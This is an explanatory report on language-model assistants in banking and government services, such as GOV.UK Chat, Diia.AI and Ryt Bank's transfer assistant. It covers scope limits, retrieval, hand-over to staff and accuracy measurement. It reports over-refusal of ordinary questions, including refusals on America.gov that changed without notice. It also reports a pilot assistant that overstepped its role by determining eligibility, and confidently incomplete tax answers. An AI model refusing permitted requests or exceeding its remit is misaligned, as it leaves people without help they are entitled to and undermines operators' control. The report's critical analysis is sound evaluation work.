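# Language-model assistants in payments and public services: setting limits, testing reliability, and correcting errors

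## What these assistants do and where they are in use

Banks, payment companies and governments now put assistants inside the apps and websites where people send money, claim benefits or ask about tax. These assistants are conversational systems that run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text they receive. A person types a request in ordinary words, and the assistant answers it, looks up the person's records, or starts the process of making a payment or issuing an official document. The British government launched an assistant in its mobile app in May 2026. Ukraine's assistant issues residency certificates, and one from a Malaysian bank makes transfers. Card networks have also run live purchases made by software.

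### How an assistant answers and acts

A model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which is unreliable for facts such as tax thresholds that change from year to year. Operators therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, does this with the government's published guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s public record of the system, *GOV.UK Chat*, gives "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a taxpayer's reference number) as a typical question.

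*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the assistant of Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, answers help questions. Suppose a customer asks how to add a favourite payee and then types "How many can I save?" The assistant first rewrites this as a full question about favourite payees, because the original words match nothing useful in a help file. An embedding model then turns the question into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search can compare the question with the stored help texts. A scoring model ranks the matches, and the language model uses the best passages and the question to write the reply.

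Retrieval controls what the model reads, but not how the model interprets it. DSIT records that GOV.UK Chat also instructs the model to ignore its training data, but a model can fail to follow such an instruction.

A language model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions that make other software read or change something. When a customer asks Ryt Bank's assistant to send 1,000 ringgit to John at a certain bank, the assistant fills in a form with five fields (recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference), and ordinary banking software processes it. The model doesn't change the account itself, but it can fill in the form incorrectly. Tool calls can also fetch a balance or request a certificate from a state register.

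The harness is the software around the model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and how its actions are checked. Part of Ryt Bank's harness sorts incoming messages, sending "pay people I owe" to the component for transfers and a question about savings interest to the component that searches the help texts. The same model can harm people in very different ways depending on whether its harness gives it a search over public guidance or a transfer tool, so a test score for the model alone is weak evidence about either system.

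### Four levels of power

The harness also fixes how much an assistant can do for, or to, its user. Four levels cover the systems now in use.

| Level | A payment request | A public-service request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Giving general information | What interest does the savings account pay? | How do I apply for a tax reference number? |
| 2. Reading the user's own records | How much did I spend on transport last month? | Has the office decided my benefit claim? |
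| 3. Preparing an action | Fill in a transfer to my landlord for me to send | Show me my traffic fine with a link to pay it |
| 4. Executing an action | Send 10 ringgit to Mike | Issue my residency certificate |

Each higher level adds a risk. At level 2 the system must identify the user, and it can disclose one person's records to another. At level 3 it can make a mistake in the draft, but the mistake does no harm until the user carries out the action. At level 4 the system itself moves the money or produces the official document.

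Level 4 covers two different arrangements. In one, the assistant drafts a payment, the user confirms the details, and separate software submits it. In the other, the user sets limits in advance and the assistant makes payments within them, perhaps days later, without anyone reviewing each payment first. The first arrangement is close to level 3 in practice, provided the user reads the details before confirming them.

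### Where each level is in use

GOV.UK Chat gives only general information. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, switched it on in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that between those dates more than 7,800 people used it and it handled more than 15,000 questions, with demand strongest on tax, driving and benefits. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, so roughly one in seventy had tried the assistant before the official launch. Two earlier pilots had drawn more than 10,000 people and 26,000 questions, and *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) put accuracy at 90% on the latest count.

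The assistant cannot see anyone's file. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could, and the Government Digital Service is working on a way to pass a conversation, with its context, to a member of staff. For now the telephone helplines stay open alongside the app, as the government promised in its launch release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026).

Three months after the launch, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental and its answers as based only on GOV.UK guidance. New users see three screens, which explain what the tool covers, warn that AI makes mistakes, and set out what happens to their conversation data. Users had told the designers that the tool felt more capable than they expected of a government chatbot. That impression is a hazard, since people who overrate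 a tool may check its answers less.

Other governments have started at the same level. Singapore had an information chatbot in beta testing by August 2026. Officials said it does not replace helplines or the officers who deal with the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The United States followed at the end of September with America.gov, which uses Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. For now it only sorts through openly available information, with Medicare enrolment and passport applications to come next year, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. Estonia's government chatbots instead infer requests from key words, without a large language model. The BBC's assessment, reported in Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*,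 is that they handle subtleties of speech less well but are unlikely to mislead.

Banks already use assistants that read personal records. Chua and colleagues cite Erica at Bank of America and Eno at Capital One, which check balances and answer common questions but do not start payments. Ryt Bank's assistant handles transfers as well as questions about balances, past transactions and spending.

Ukraine has gone furthest among governments. Its assistant, Diia.AI, runs on Diia, the state platform for documents and services. In *Diia.AI*, Fedorov, then the digital minister, announced an open beta on the web portal with one service, an income certificate that the user requests in the chat. On 14 May 2026, the day of the British launch, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine added the assistant to the Diia mobile app, with residency certificates for adults and children. The assistant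 also notifies users of any traffic fine and includes a payment link, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The certificates are level 4, but the fine notice is level 3 because the user still has to open the link and pay. The ministry said the assistant was still in open beta.

An early count of Diia.AI's use from Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, gave more than 35,000 users and over 1,000 documents. By March 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reported more than 200,000 users and over 6,000 certificates. The acting minister later said that more than 350,000 people had tested it, according to Glavnoe's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services*. The two counts that include documents work out at about three documents for every hundred users. Diia.AI also gives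 step-by-step guidance on any service on the portal, according to the OECD's register of AI policies, so most people who tried this level 4 assistant were probably using it at level 1, or just looking. Biometric Update reports that Britain's Government Digital Service nonetheless cites Diia.AI as its inspiration for moving from answering questions to carrying out actions.

Ryt Bank's customers routinely use an assistant to make transfers. A customer types an instruction or uploads a photograph of a bill, the assistant prepares the transfer, and the customer approves, edits or declines it before the bank sends anything. Chua and colleagues compare this with a conventional transfer, which they say takes five to eight screens and 30 to 45 seconds. They report more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month, or between one and two per user. The researchers work at the bank, its sister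 laboratory and a Malaysian university, and no one outside these institutions has published a check of the figures.

The card networks are building the arrangement in which customers give permission in advance. Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, lets an AI agent pay with a customer's card within limits the customer has set. Electronic Payments International reports that its first transactions in Australia were in January 2026, on a Commonwealth Bank debit card, and its first in New Zealand were in February, with Westpac. Europe's first followed on 2 March, and Santander (2026) announced it jointly with Mastercard. The payment ran through the bank's live payment systems but in a controlled environment, and Santander said it was not a commercial rollout. The purchase was a T-shirt, according to The Independent's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (2026). Two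 days later, Mastercard (2026) reported that an agent had booked and paid for a ride to Singapore's Changi Airport. Later that month, in another release, Mastercard (2026) named seventeen banks and payment firms that had taken part in live transactions across Latin America and the Caribbean.

These announcements show that the payment systems can process an agent's purchase, but one T-shirt purchase can't show how often an agent buys the wrong thing. The Paypers reports that competitor Visa expanded its Agentic Ready programme worldwide in late April 2026, and that American Express, another competitor, released a developer kit with a promise to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. In the same article, Chargebacks911, which sells dispute-handling software, warns that the networks have left liability largely open. The company profits from that worry, but the gap is real, because card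 disputes depend on what the cardholder decided to buy, and here the cardholder decided only on the agent's limits.

### What makes a request high-stakes

A high-stakes request is one where a wrong answer or action can make the user lose money, an entitlement or legal standing. The assistant's level of power is not a reliable guide to the stakes. Santander's agent was operating at level 4 when it bought a T-shirt. Telling someone whether tax is due on a house they plan to give away requires only level 1, but the tax bill may be thousands of times the price of the T-shirt.

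How serious an error is depends partly on the size of the possible loss, and on who bears it. A week's benefit payment matters much more to the claimant than to the state. It also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. A shop will usually take back a T-shirt, but money sent to a stranger's account has to be recovered, and a gift of a house is hard to reverse when the tax turns out to be due after all. Deadlines matter too, because an error that the user could have corrected earlier may be final once the period for a claim or an appeal has closed.

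Users are also less likely to notice errors in public services than in payments, even where the assistant can only answer questions. A person who sends money knows whom they meant to pay and how much, so they have a fair chance of noticing a wrong name on the screen, and a wrong payment at least shows up on a statement. Someone who asks a tax question does not know the answer, so they are less likely to recognize a wrong one. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify for a benefit, they make no claim, so no office refuses them and the loss does not appear in any record.

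### How assistants fail

LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. Several answers were good, but the assistant wrongly told the testers that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains that tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. A person who relied on the assistant's answer could give away the house before learning of the tax.

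Incomplete answers are harder to spot because every sentence in them may be true for some people. The testers wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. The assistant began with a confident no. That is correct if the pension is their only income, but the charge depends on total taxable income, and a modest second income would take them over the £35,000 threshold. The reply then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance, but LITRG worried that many people stop reading after the first line. Incomplete answers seem to be common. The Government Digital Service reports that when assessors mark GOV.UK Chat's answers as inaccurate, the assistant has often dealt with some parts of a question and missed others.

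An assistant can take a wrong action only if it has a tool to act with. It might pay the wrong John in the contact list, enter 500 instead of 50, or order a certificate for the wrong child. Hallucinations, meaning statements without a basis in fact, appeared in fewer than 1.5% of cases in Ryt Bank's production logs, mostly in answers to general questions. Chua and colleagues say that such errors are rare in transfers and that the bank's checks catch them before execution, but they do not report how many transfers went wrong, the figure an outside judge would most want.

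An assistant can also reach the right result while skipping a required step. For example, it might send the correct sum to the correct person without showing the legally required fee notice, or file a claim without reading out the declaration that the claimant must accept. A test that checks only the final balance or the finished form will count such a run as a success, which is a false pass, and the user may learn of the missing step only in a dispute.

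Over-refusal is the failure to do something that the rules allow or require, and it harms a user with a deadline as much as a wrong answer would. In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some people got no answer to ordinary questions because they phrased them in a way that the system could not answer with confidence. The Government Digital Service responded by having the assistant ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous.

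Users need a settled, visible rule to tell whether an assistant was right to refuse a question, as the first day of America.gov showed. Its chatbot initially used federal sources to answer questions about the 2020 election and presidential term limits. Later it began refusing some questions as "political", including whether Donald Trump had been impeached, according to Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot*. The site had promised to stay out of politics, so by its own rule the early answers may have been the error. Yet an impeachment is a matter of congressional record, and a citizen could reasonably expect a government information service to confirm it. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* objected less to the refusals than to the answers changing without visible notice to users.

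## Deciding which requests the assistant may handle

Visitors to America.gov could not tell which questions its chatbot would accept, because its refusals changed within a day without visible notice. An operator can avoid this by writing down before launch which requests the assistant may answer or act on (its scope limits) and announcing any change.

### Setting the limits

The first step is to list what people will ask, which may have little to do with what the operator built the assistant for. Helpline records, pilot conversations and other messages from the public are good sources. When the Government Digital Service (GDS) set out its plans for GOV.UK Chat in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), readers used the comments to ask for help with their own affairs. One wanted to change a phone number, another to cancel a visa application and get the fee back, and another to find an adviser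 for a tax return. GOV.UK Chat can't do any of these things, but people will ask it to, so it needs a suitable response.

The operator then rates each request by harm and reversibility, which together largely determine the stakes. The operator uses these ratings to assign one of five responses: answer, ask a clarifying question, give a partial answer, hand over to staff, or refuse.

| Request | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Response |
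|---|---|---|---|
| How do I renew my driving licence? | Low | Yes | Answer, with a link to the guidance |
| My pension is £33,000. Must I give back my heating payment? | Moderate | Usually | Ask about other taxable income, then answer |
| How can I reduce inheritance tax on my estate? | High | Often not | Give a partial answer: the published rules on gifts and exemptions, but no plan |
| I have just sent money to a fraudster | High | Only if someone acts quickly | Hand over at once |
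| Which fund should I put my savings in? (to a bank without permission to advise) | High | Only in part | Refuse, explain why, and say who can advise |

The assistant should ask a clarifying question when a missing fact would change the answer. If published guidance covers only part of a request, the assistant can answer that part and say what it has left out. Staff should take over when the answer depends on records or judgement that only they have. The assistant should refuse a request only when nobody at the organisation can or may deal with it, and should then tell the user where else to go. For requests to move money, scope limits determine whether the assistant may make transfers at all, and separate spending limits determine how much it may send.

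Two staff members who read the written rule should choose the same response to a request. If they disagree, a language model will probably handle the request inconsistently too.

### How GOV.UK Chat sorts questions

GOV.UK Chat first checks each question without using a language model. Software looks for patterns such as an email address or 16 digits in a row, which suggests a bank card number. According to DSIT's public record of the system, the software rejects any question that contains such a pattern and tells the user. The DSIT terms that users accept before starting also require them to keep personal data out of their questions.

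The question router uses a language model to label the user's intent in each remaining question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that GOV.UK content can answer. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the model does this through a tool call, picking one response strategy from a fixed set defined by engineers. GDS wants the router to help people ask clearer questions, stop the system from answering harmful or irrelevant ones, and offer a way forward to people whose request the assistant cannot fulfil.

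The model that sorts questions can misapply a sound rule, so the team tests this router on questions paired with their correct labels. DSIT's record lists precision and recall among its measures for components of this kind. For the label "request for advice", precision is the share of questions given that label that actually ask for advice. When precision is low, the assistant turns away ordinary questions. Recall is the share of all requests for advice that the router catches. When recall is low, the assistant is more likely to give advice it should have declined to give.

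After the assistant writes an answer, another language model checks it and withholds it if it contains advice or falls short on tone or quality. The router and this final check both seem to have blocked requests in the test described in Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the British consumer group, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the assistant replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, a different message said that the response did not meet the content guidelines, which suggests that the router had let the question through and the final check had then rejected the answer. The assistant also did not answer a reworded question about reducing the value of her estate.

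There are good reasons for the GOV.UK chatbot to decline a request for a plan to shrink an estate. Such a plan depends on the person's family and property, but the chatbot cannot see the user's file. If the plan contains a mistake, the heirs may discover it only after the person has died. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the government said at launch that the tool is not designed to give personalised advice. The chatbot also does not draw on the manuals of HMRC, the British tax authority, so Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries* says it is unlikely to be useful beyond basic tax questions.

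Even so, the assistant should have given Flanagan a partial answer. GOV.UK has guidance on gifts and exemptions, and GDS says that the assistant gives partial answers when it cannot find a complete one. Refusing questions about how to reduce the tax most affects people who don't already know that gifts matter, because they don't know to ask the factual question of which gifts are exempt.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) added clarifying questions after its web pilot. It reported that by March 2026 the answer rate, the share of in-scope questions that receive an answer, was 88%. GDS gave no rate from before the change, so it is unclear how much the clarifying questions contributed. The rate also excludes questions the operator has ruled out of scope. An operator could raise it by narrowing the scope, without helping more people, so operators should also publish the share of questions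 they rule out.

Another government team, AI Studio, reviewed 200 real questions and answers from a retrieval system connected to GOV.UK. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk reports that answering straight away could lead the system to misread what people needed. But asking a clarifying question is not always the remedy, and it adds a step for the user. When one user asked for the State Pension age, the system replied that it had no specific information and linked to an online checker. Kowalczyk's improved version first gives the age, which is 66 for most people today and will rise to 67 by March 2028, and then offers help with planning for retirement.

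### Where information becomes advice

Banks also separate information from advice, but in banking the law defines the boundary. In May 2026, Commonwealth Bank of Australia began testing CommBank Companion, an assistant in its banking app. Customers can ask which subscriptions they pay for, or whether they could afford the repayments on a property with a 20% deposit at their current spending. CommBank (2026) says the assistant will not provide financial advice or credit assistance on regulated products, or make decisions on customers' behalf.

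Some of the bank's own example questions come close to the line between information and recommendation. A business owner can ask Companion to compare an overdraft with a business loan. A list of rates and fees is information, but telling the owner that the loan would suit them better is a recommendation. The affordability question is similar. The calculation is simple arithmetic, but a customer may take "yes, you can afford it" to mean the bank thinks they should borrow.

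Michael Baumann, who runs digital services and AI at CBA, said about half of the questions in limited testing concerned spending and saving. He acknowledged in iTnews' *CBA's AI Companion is expected to face some hard questions* that Companion sometimes cannot answer because a customer is clearly asking for financial advice. Letting it give advice would probably require a change in law and regulation, which Baumann would like to explore because the bank already holds the customer's data and history. A bank also has products to sell, which is a good reason to hold its assistant to an adviser's duties if it starts giving advice. In October 2026 the bank's in-app chat was still open only to selected customers, according to Murdoch and Thomas in *CBA chief Matt Comyn says Australia must retain economic value of AI*.

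Under rules in force since 6 April 2026, British firms can apply for permission to give "targeted support" on pensions and investments, a new category between generic guidance and regulated advice. *PS25/22* (2025), a policy statement from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines this as suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. Lovegrove, in *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22*, says that it stops short of personal recommendations.

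Suppose a customer asks a British bank's assistant about investing. Stating a fund's annual charge is giving information. Suggesting a type of fund to everyone who holds a lot of cash and no investments could be targeted support, if the bank has permission to provide it and has designed the suggestion for that group. Telling this customer to put £5,000 into a particular fund is a personal recommendation. A language model can move from one to the next within a paragraph, even when the question was neutral, so the operator has to check the answer as well as the question.

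The rules on financial advice are still changing. The FCA's *CP26/10* (2026) consulted until May on making simplified forms of advice easier to give, and Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, expects final rules at the end of the year. A bank's limits on what its assistant may handle therefore need a date and someone responsible for revising them when the law changes.

Government assistants have no comparable set of permissions to follow, and the hardest limit to set for them concerns eligibility. America.gov answers questions about eligibility for benefits but cannot yet file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

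Govt.nz, New Zealand's government website, met the same difficulty when it piloted an assistant that drew on selected government sites. It found that people came to complete a task, often during a stressful life event, and struggled most when a question involved several agencies or complex eligibility rules. They wanted clear next steps and valued seeing how the information applied to their own situation. Most participants (85%) said the assistant was more efficient than their previous ways of finding government information. Govt.nz does not report how many people took part. It also gives no accuracy rate, so some participants may have been satisfied with answers that were quick but wrong.

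The assistant sometimes went beyond guidance by trying to fill in forms or determine eligibility itself, which confused people and duplicated tools on agency websites. It also misunderstood some users and gave wrong answers with too much certainty, though clarifying questions and safeguards against overconfidence helped. Govt.nz concluded that an assistant should guide people to transactional tools rather than carry out transactions itself. On that view, an assistant can explain the conditions for a benefit and help someone see which ones matter for them, then link to the agency's own tool to determine eligibility.

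### What refusing costs

GDS argues that where guidance is thin, a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one. Even answers on well-covered subjects can mislead. When Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income, the assistant gave correct thresholds and a correct deadline but didn't mention that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses, or that mortgage interest is not a simple expense to deduct. Limiting an assistant to fewer types of request prevents some errors of this kind and leaves testers less to cover.

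But people the assistant turns away still need an answer. The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve around 23 million consumers in Britain. Some of them will ask a general-purpose chatbot. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites a Guardian report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free savings account with a £20,000 limit. In GDS's own comparison, GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government.

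The FCA also does not regulate these general tools, according to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, whereas a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably be within its remit. A strict limit on a bank's assistant can therefore push a customer from a regulated service to an unregulated one. The Mills Review, a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, recognised this problem in July 2026. It recommended that the regulator examine the effect of general-purpose models within three to six months, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) adds that the review called for a trusted public-interest AI service to help people understand financial decisions.

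This calculation compares the effects of wider and narrower limits. The first column uses GOV.UK Chat's reported 88% answer rate and 90% accuracy. The second uses a hypothetical stricter setting that answers 70% of questions with 96% accuracy.

| Of 1,000 in-scope questions | Reported rates | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 792 | 672 |
| Faulty answers | 88 | 28 |
| Unanswered | 120 | 300 |

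The figures assume that the accuracy rate applies to the questions answered, so 10% of 880 answers are faulty. The next section explains how GDS measured the 90%. The stricter setting avoids 60 faulty answers but leaves 180 more people without an answer. If *f* is the average harm to the user from a faulty answer and *u* is the average harm from an unanswered question, the stricter setting is better only when 60*f* is greater than 180*u*, which means a faulty answer must do more than three times as much harm as an unanswered question.

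A wrong answer to a question about giving away a house could cost someone thousands of pounds in tax, while a refusal might mean an hour on the telephone. If the question is which form renews a driving licence, a wrong answer may do little more harm than no answer. A single level of strictness will therefore be wrong for many subjects, and operators should set it separately for each type of request, using the harm ratings from their original list.

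What people do after a refusal can change the result. Suppose that everyone without an answer asks another source, which gives a faulty answer with probability *p*, and that its errors are as harmful as the assistant's. The total number of faulty answers is then 88 + 120*p* at the reported rates and 28 + 300*p* under the stricter setting. These totals are equal when *p* is one third, and above that the stricter setting causes more faulty answers than it prevents. If the other source is a well-informed member of staff, *p* is close to zero and strict limits do much less harm.

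### Handing over to staff

GDS plans to add hand-over to GOV.UK Chat, and demand may be manageable at first. The service received about 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before its official launch. If all of them were in scope and 12% went unanswered, there would be about 37 unanswered questions a day. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. Requests that need access to someone's file would add to the 37, as would growth in users.

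In a good hand-over, staff learn what the user asked, what the assistant told the user, whether there is a deadline, and whether the user has proved their identity. Otherwise the user has to start again, and staff may not know there is a wrong answer to correct. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that Commonwealth Bank uses a separate AI system to direct incoming messages, and that it can pass a sensitive conversation to a specialist while AI supplies a summary and possible replies. A summary can repeat the assistant's misunderstanding, so staff need the full conversation too.

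The assistant also has to detect when someone needs help from a person, even if they have not asked for it. Companion checks for signs of problem gambling, financial abuse and hardship so that the bank can offer customers who show them support from a specialist team. Cases of abuse need particular care because an abusive partner may be reading the customer's messages.

The bank says that in May 2026 about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions were resolved within the messaging channel. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the bank counts customers who give up. Counting how many people return with the same problem within a few days would better test whether the assistant had helped them.

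A hand-over also depends on having enough staff. In 2025, after pressure from a union, Commonwealth Bank had to reverse a plan to cut around 45 customer-service jobs because of new AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. The British government cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. Even if that is right, at least half the questions would need another source of help, and those are likely to be the harder ones.

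When no staff are available, the assistant should keep to its limits and arrange for a reply. Q, the assistant at Australia's Macquarie Bank, hands conversations to staff by message, so customers can leave and return later, according to Computer Weekly's *Macquarie Bank rolls out AI agent to personalise customer support*. This suits questions that can wait, provided the customer knows roughly when to expect an answer. Someone facing a benefit deadline also needs a dated record that they asked for help in time. A customer who has just paid a fraudster needs a line staffed at all hours, because the money may be gone by morning.

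## Answering from official guidance and measuring accuracy

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions, so whether it is fit for use depends mainly on how often those answers are right. The government puts that figure at 90%. Knowing how the assistant builds an answer makes the figure easier to judge, because each step prevents some errors and misses others.

### How GOV.UK Chat builds an answer

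Before the assistant answers any questions, software filters GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, removing whole documents of the types most likely to contain personal data. DSIT estimated in October 2025 that about 100,000 pages remained. The filter also favours authoritative and up-to-date sources, according to GDS, but removing whole documents can discard useful guidance along with the personal data. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the assistant's search index, so the assistant should not quote an old tax threshold after the official page has changed. These steps do not help if the department has left its page out of date or never covered the point.

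Software then splits the remaining pages along their headings into about 700,000 passages, or roughly seven per page. Each passage keeps the headings above it and a description of its page. Without them, a sentence about Scotland could be mistaken for a rule for the whole UK. But splitting can separate a rule from its exception, and if the search finds only the rule, the model does not receive the exception.

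When a question arrives, the system looks for passages with a similar meaning, as Ryt Bank's help search does. This method works well with everyday wording. When LITRG's testers asked about a "heating payment", the assistant correctly interpreted this as the winter fuel payment. The method works less well when people don't know what to ask about. When the Which? writer asked about tax on rental income, the answer left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. A question about the rules themselves got a detailed answer with thresholds and starting dates, so the guidance was available, but a new landlord who hadn't heard of the rules wouldn't have known to ask about them.

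The next step, re-ranking, reorders the search results before the model reads the best ones. GDS staff reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each a weight so that, for example, current guidance should rank above an old announcement. Because the weights depend on the type of document and not the user's circumstances, a general guide can outrank the specialist page containing the exception that applies to the user.

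The model receives the chosen passages with instructions to answer only from them and to cite the ones it uses. GDS says this approach has significantly improved accuracy and completeness and helps the model avoid inventing links. A genuine link lets the user check the answer, but the model can still misread the linked page or apply it to a case the page does not cover.

The checks before and after this step are a weak defence against such mistakes. The personal-data filter and the question router screen only the question, so they cannot catch a faulty answer. Finally, another model checks the answer, and the rejection message that Which?'s writer received suggests that this check can block unclear or misleading text as well as advice. But it passed the answer that no tax would be due on a gifted house. A reviewer needs the correct rule to spot a fluent statement of a wrong one, and DSIT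 does not say whether the reviewing model is given the source passages.

Reviewing a finished answer also limits how fast the assistant can respond, and users wait 10.7 seconds on average. The Government Digital Service found that users liked seeing the first part of an answer while the model was still writing the rest, but it would have to redesign some of its checks to allow this.

### What the 90% measures

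GDS evaluates the system on six criteria. The examples of failure in this table are illustrations.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer follows the retrieved GOV.UK text | The model adds an income limit it learned in training |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | A question about the heating payment gets an answer about the State Pension |
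| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | The answer gives the wrong income limit |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | The answer does not mention that other income counts |
| Reliability | Answers and performance are consistent | The same question gets a yes today and a no tomorrow |
| Reputational safety | The system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | A user tricks the assistant into insulting a minister |

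An answer can be grounded but inaccurate if the search returns the wrong page and the model summarises it faithfully. An operator that reports only groundedness could therefore publish a high score for an assistant that often misleads people.

Content designers at GDS and subject experts from several departments read and score the assistant's conversations. To test each change quickly, GDS also uses a language model to compare the assistant's replies with "ideal answers" to an unpublished set of questions. DSIT lists factual precision and factual recall among the measures used in this comparison. In such tests, precision is usually the share of statements in the reply that the ideal answer supports, and recall is the share of facts in the ideal answer that appear in the reply. Automated monitoring continues after launch.

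Two public pilots supplied real questions. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version of the assistant 23,838 questions, and reviewers scored 1,084 of its answers. In the second, 641 people with a test version of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, and reviewers assessed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% at its latest. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for content published on GOV.UK, so a reply that is mostly right but leaves out a condition should fail.

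The Government Digital Service does not say which sample produced the 90% score. The consumer group Which? attributes it to "final testing", which suggests it came from the app pilot. But the score combines expert and automated grading, so it could also come from a separate set of test questions.

If the 90% figure did come from the 1,338 answers in the app pilot, its sampling error would be small, with a 95% margin of about 1.6 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,338)). With the 1,084 answers from the web pilot, the margin would be 1.8 points. The true margin is probably a little wider in both cases, because each person asked several questions that were often related.

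The choice of questions can change the result much more. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 95% of simple questions but only 70% of questions that depend on personal circumstances. If a fifth of all questions depend on circumstances, its overall accuracy is 90%. If half do, the same assistant's overall accuracy is 82.5%.

The pilot participants were not typical of the public. The Government Digital Service (GDS) aimed the web pilot at people who rely on GOV.UK to run a business (GDS, 2024). The app pilot used TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so it excluded Android users. In May 2026 GDS said that performance since the app's release matched the recent pilot, but gave no figure or breakdown by topic.

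An overall percentage also gives every error the same weight. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy, so each gets 100 wrong. If five of the first assistant's errors could cause someone to lose money or an entitlement, compared with 50 of the second's, an operator might reasonably launch the first and hold back the second.

User ratings can't fill this gap. In the first test in 2023, just under 65% of users were satisfied, although GDS found that accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK requires. In the app pilot, 64% were satisfied, although accuracy had improved. The later figure appears to rest on only 45 survey responses, so satisfaction may have risen or fallen by several points. Users are also poor judges of accuracy. GDS (2024) found that some believed the answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would spot any mistake.

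In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament that the government assessed the assistant partly through "independent evaluation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She named the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and Anthropic, which supplies the model, for their work on safeguards against misuse, but she named no outside evaluator of accuracy. The most useful outside evidence on accuracy comes from tax specialists who tried the assistant themselves.

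### How official text can produce a misleading answer

LITRG's test covered common tax questions, from who must file a return to who is exempt from the digital reporting rules. Some answers were very good. When the testers asked whether £5,000 in bank interest meant they had to file a tax return, the assistant correctly said that this was below the £10,000 at which savings income requires registration. It added that other factors could still make a return necessary and explained how the tax authority collects tax from people who do not file one.

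The answer about the gifted house failed because the tax rule differs from common sense. Tax law generally treats a gift of a house as a sale at market value. If a woman bought a house for £150,000 and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000, she has a gain of £100,000 even though she receives no money. She may still owe nothing, for example if the house was her only home the whole time she owned it. The assistant should have said that tax may be due and asked about facts like these.

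LITRG does not explain how the assistant reached its answer, but the assistant could have misapplied true statements from official guidance. Gifts between spouses are generally free of capital gains tax, and the assistant might have extended that rule to a sister. Or it might have used guidance on inheritance tax, which covers gifts of property under different rules. In either case, the passage would be correct and the link would lead to a real government page. An automated judge that looked only for similar statements in the retrieved text might pass the answer, while one that compared it with an expert's answer should reject it.

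In the answer about the heating payment, the assistant treated the testers' £33,000 pension as their whole taxable income. Another £2,500 in rental income would put them over the £35,000 threshold, and they would have to give the payment back.

This reply also shows a weakness in grading by counting facts, because its later advice to check the threshold was sound and would count in its favor. A reply with four correct statements out of five has a factual precision of 80%, even if the one error is a confident "no" in the opening sentence, the statement most people will act on.

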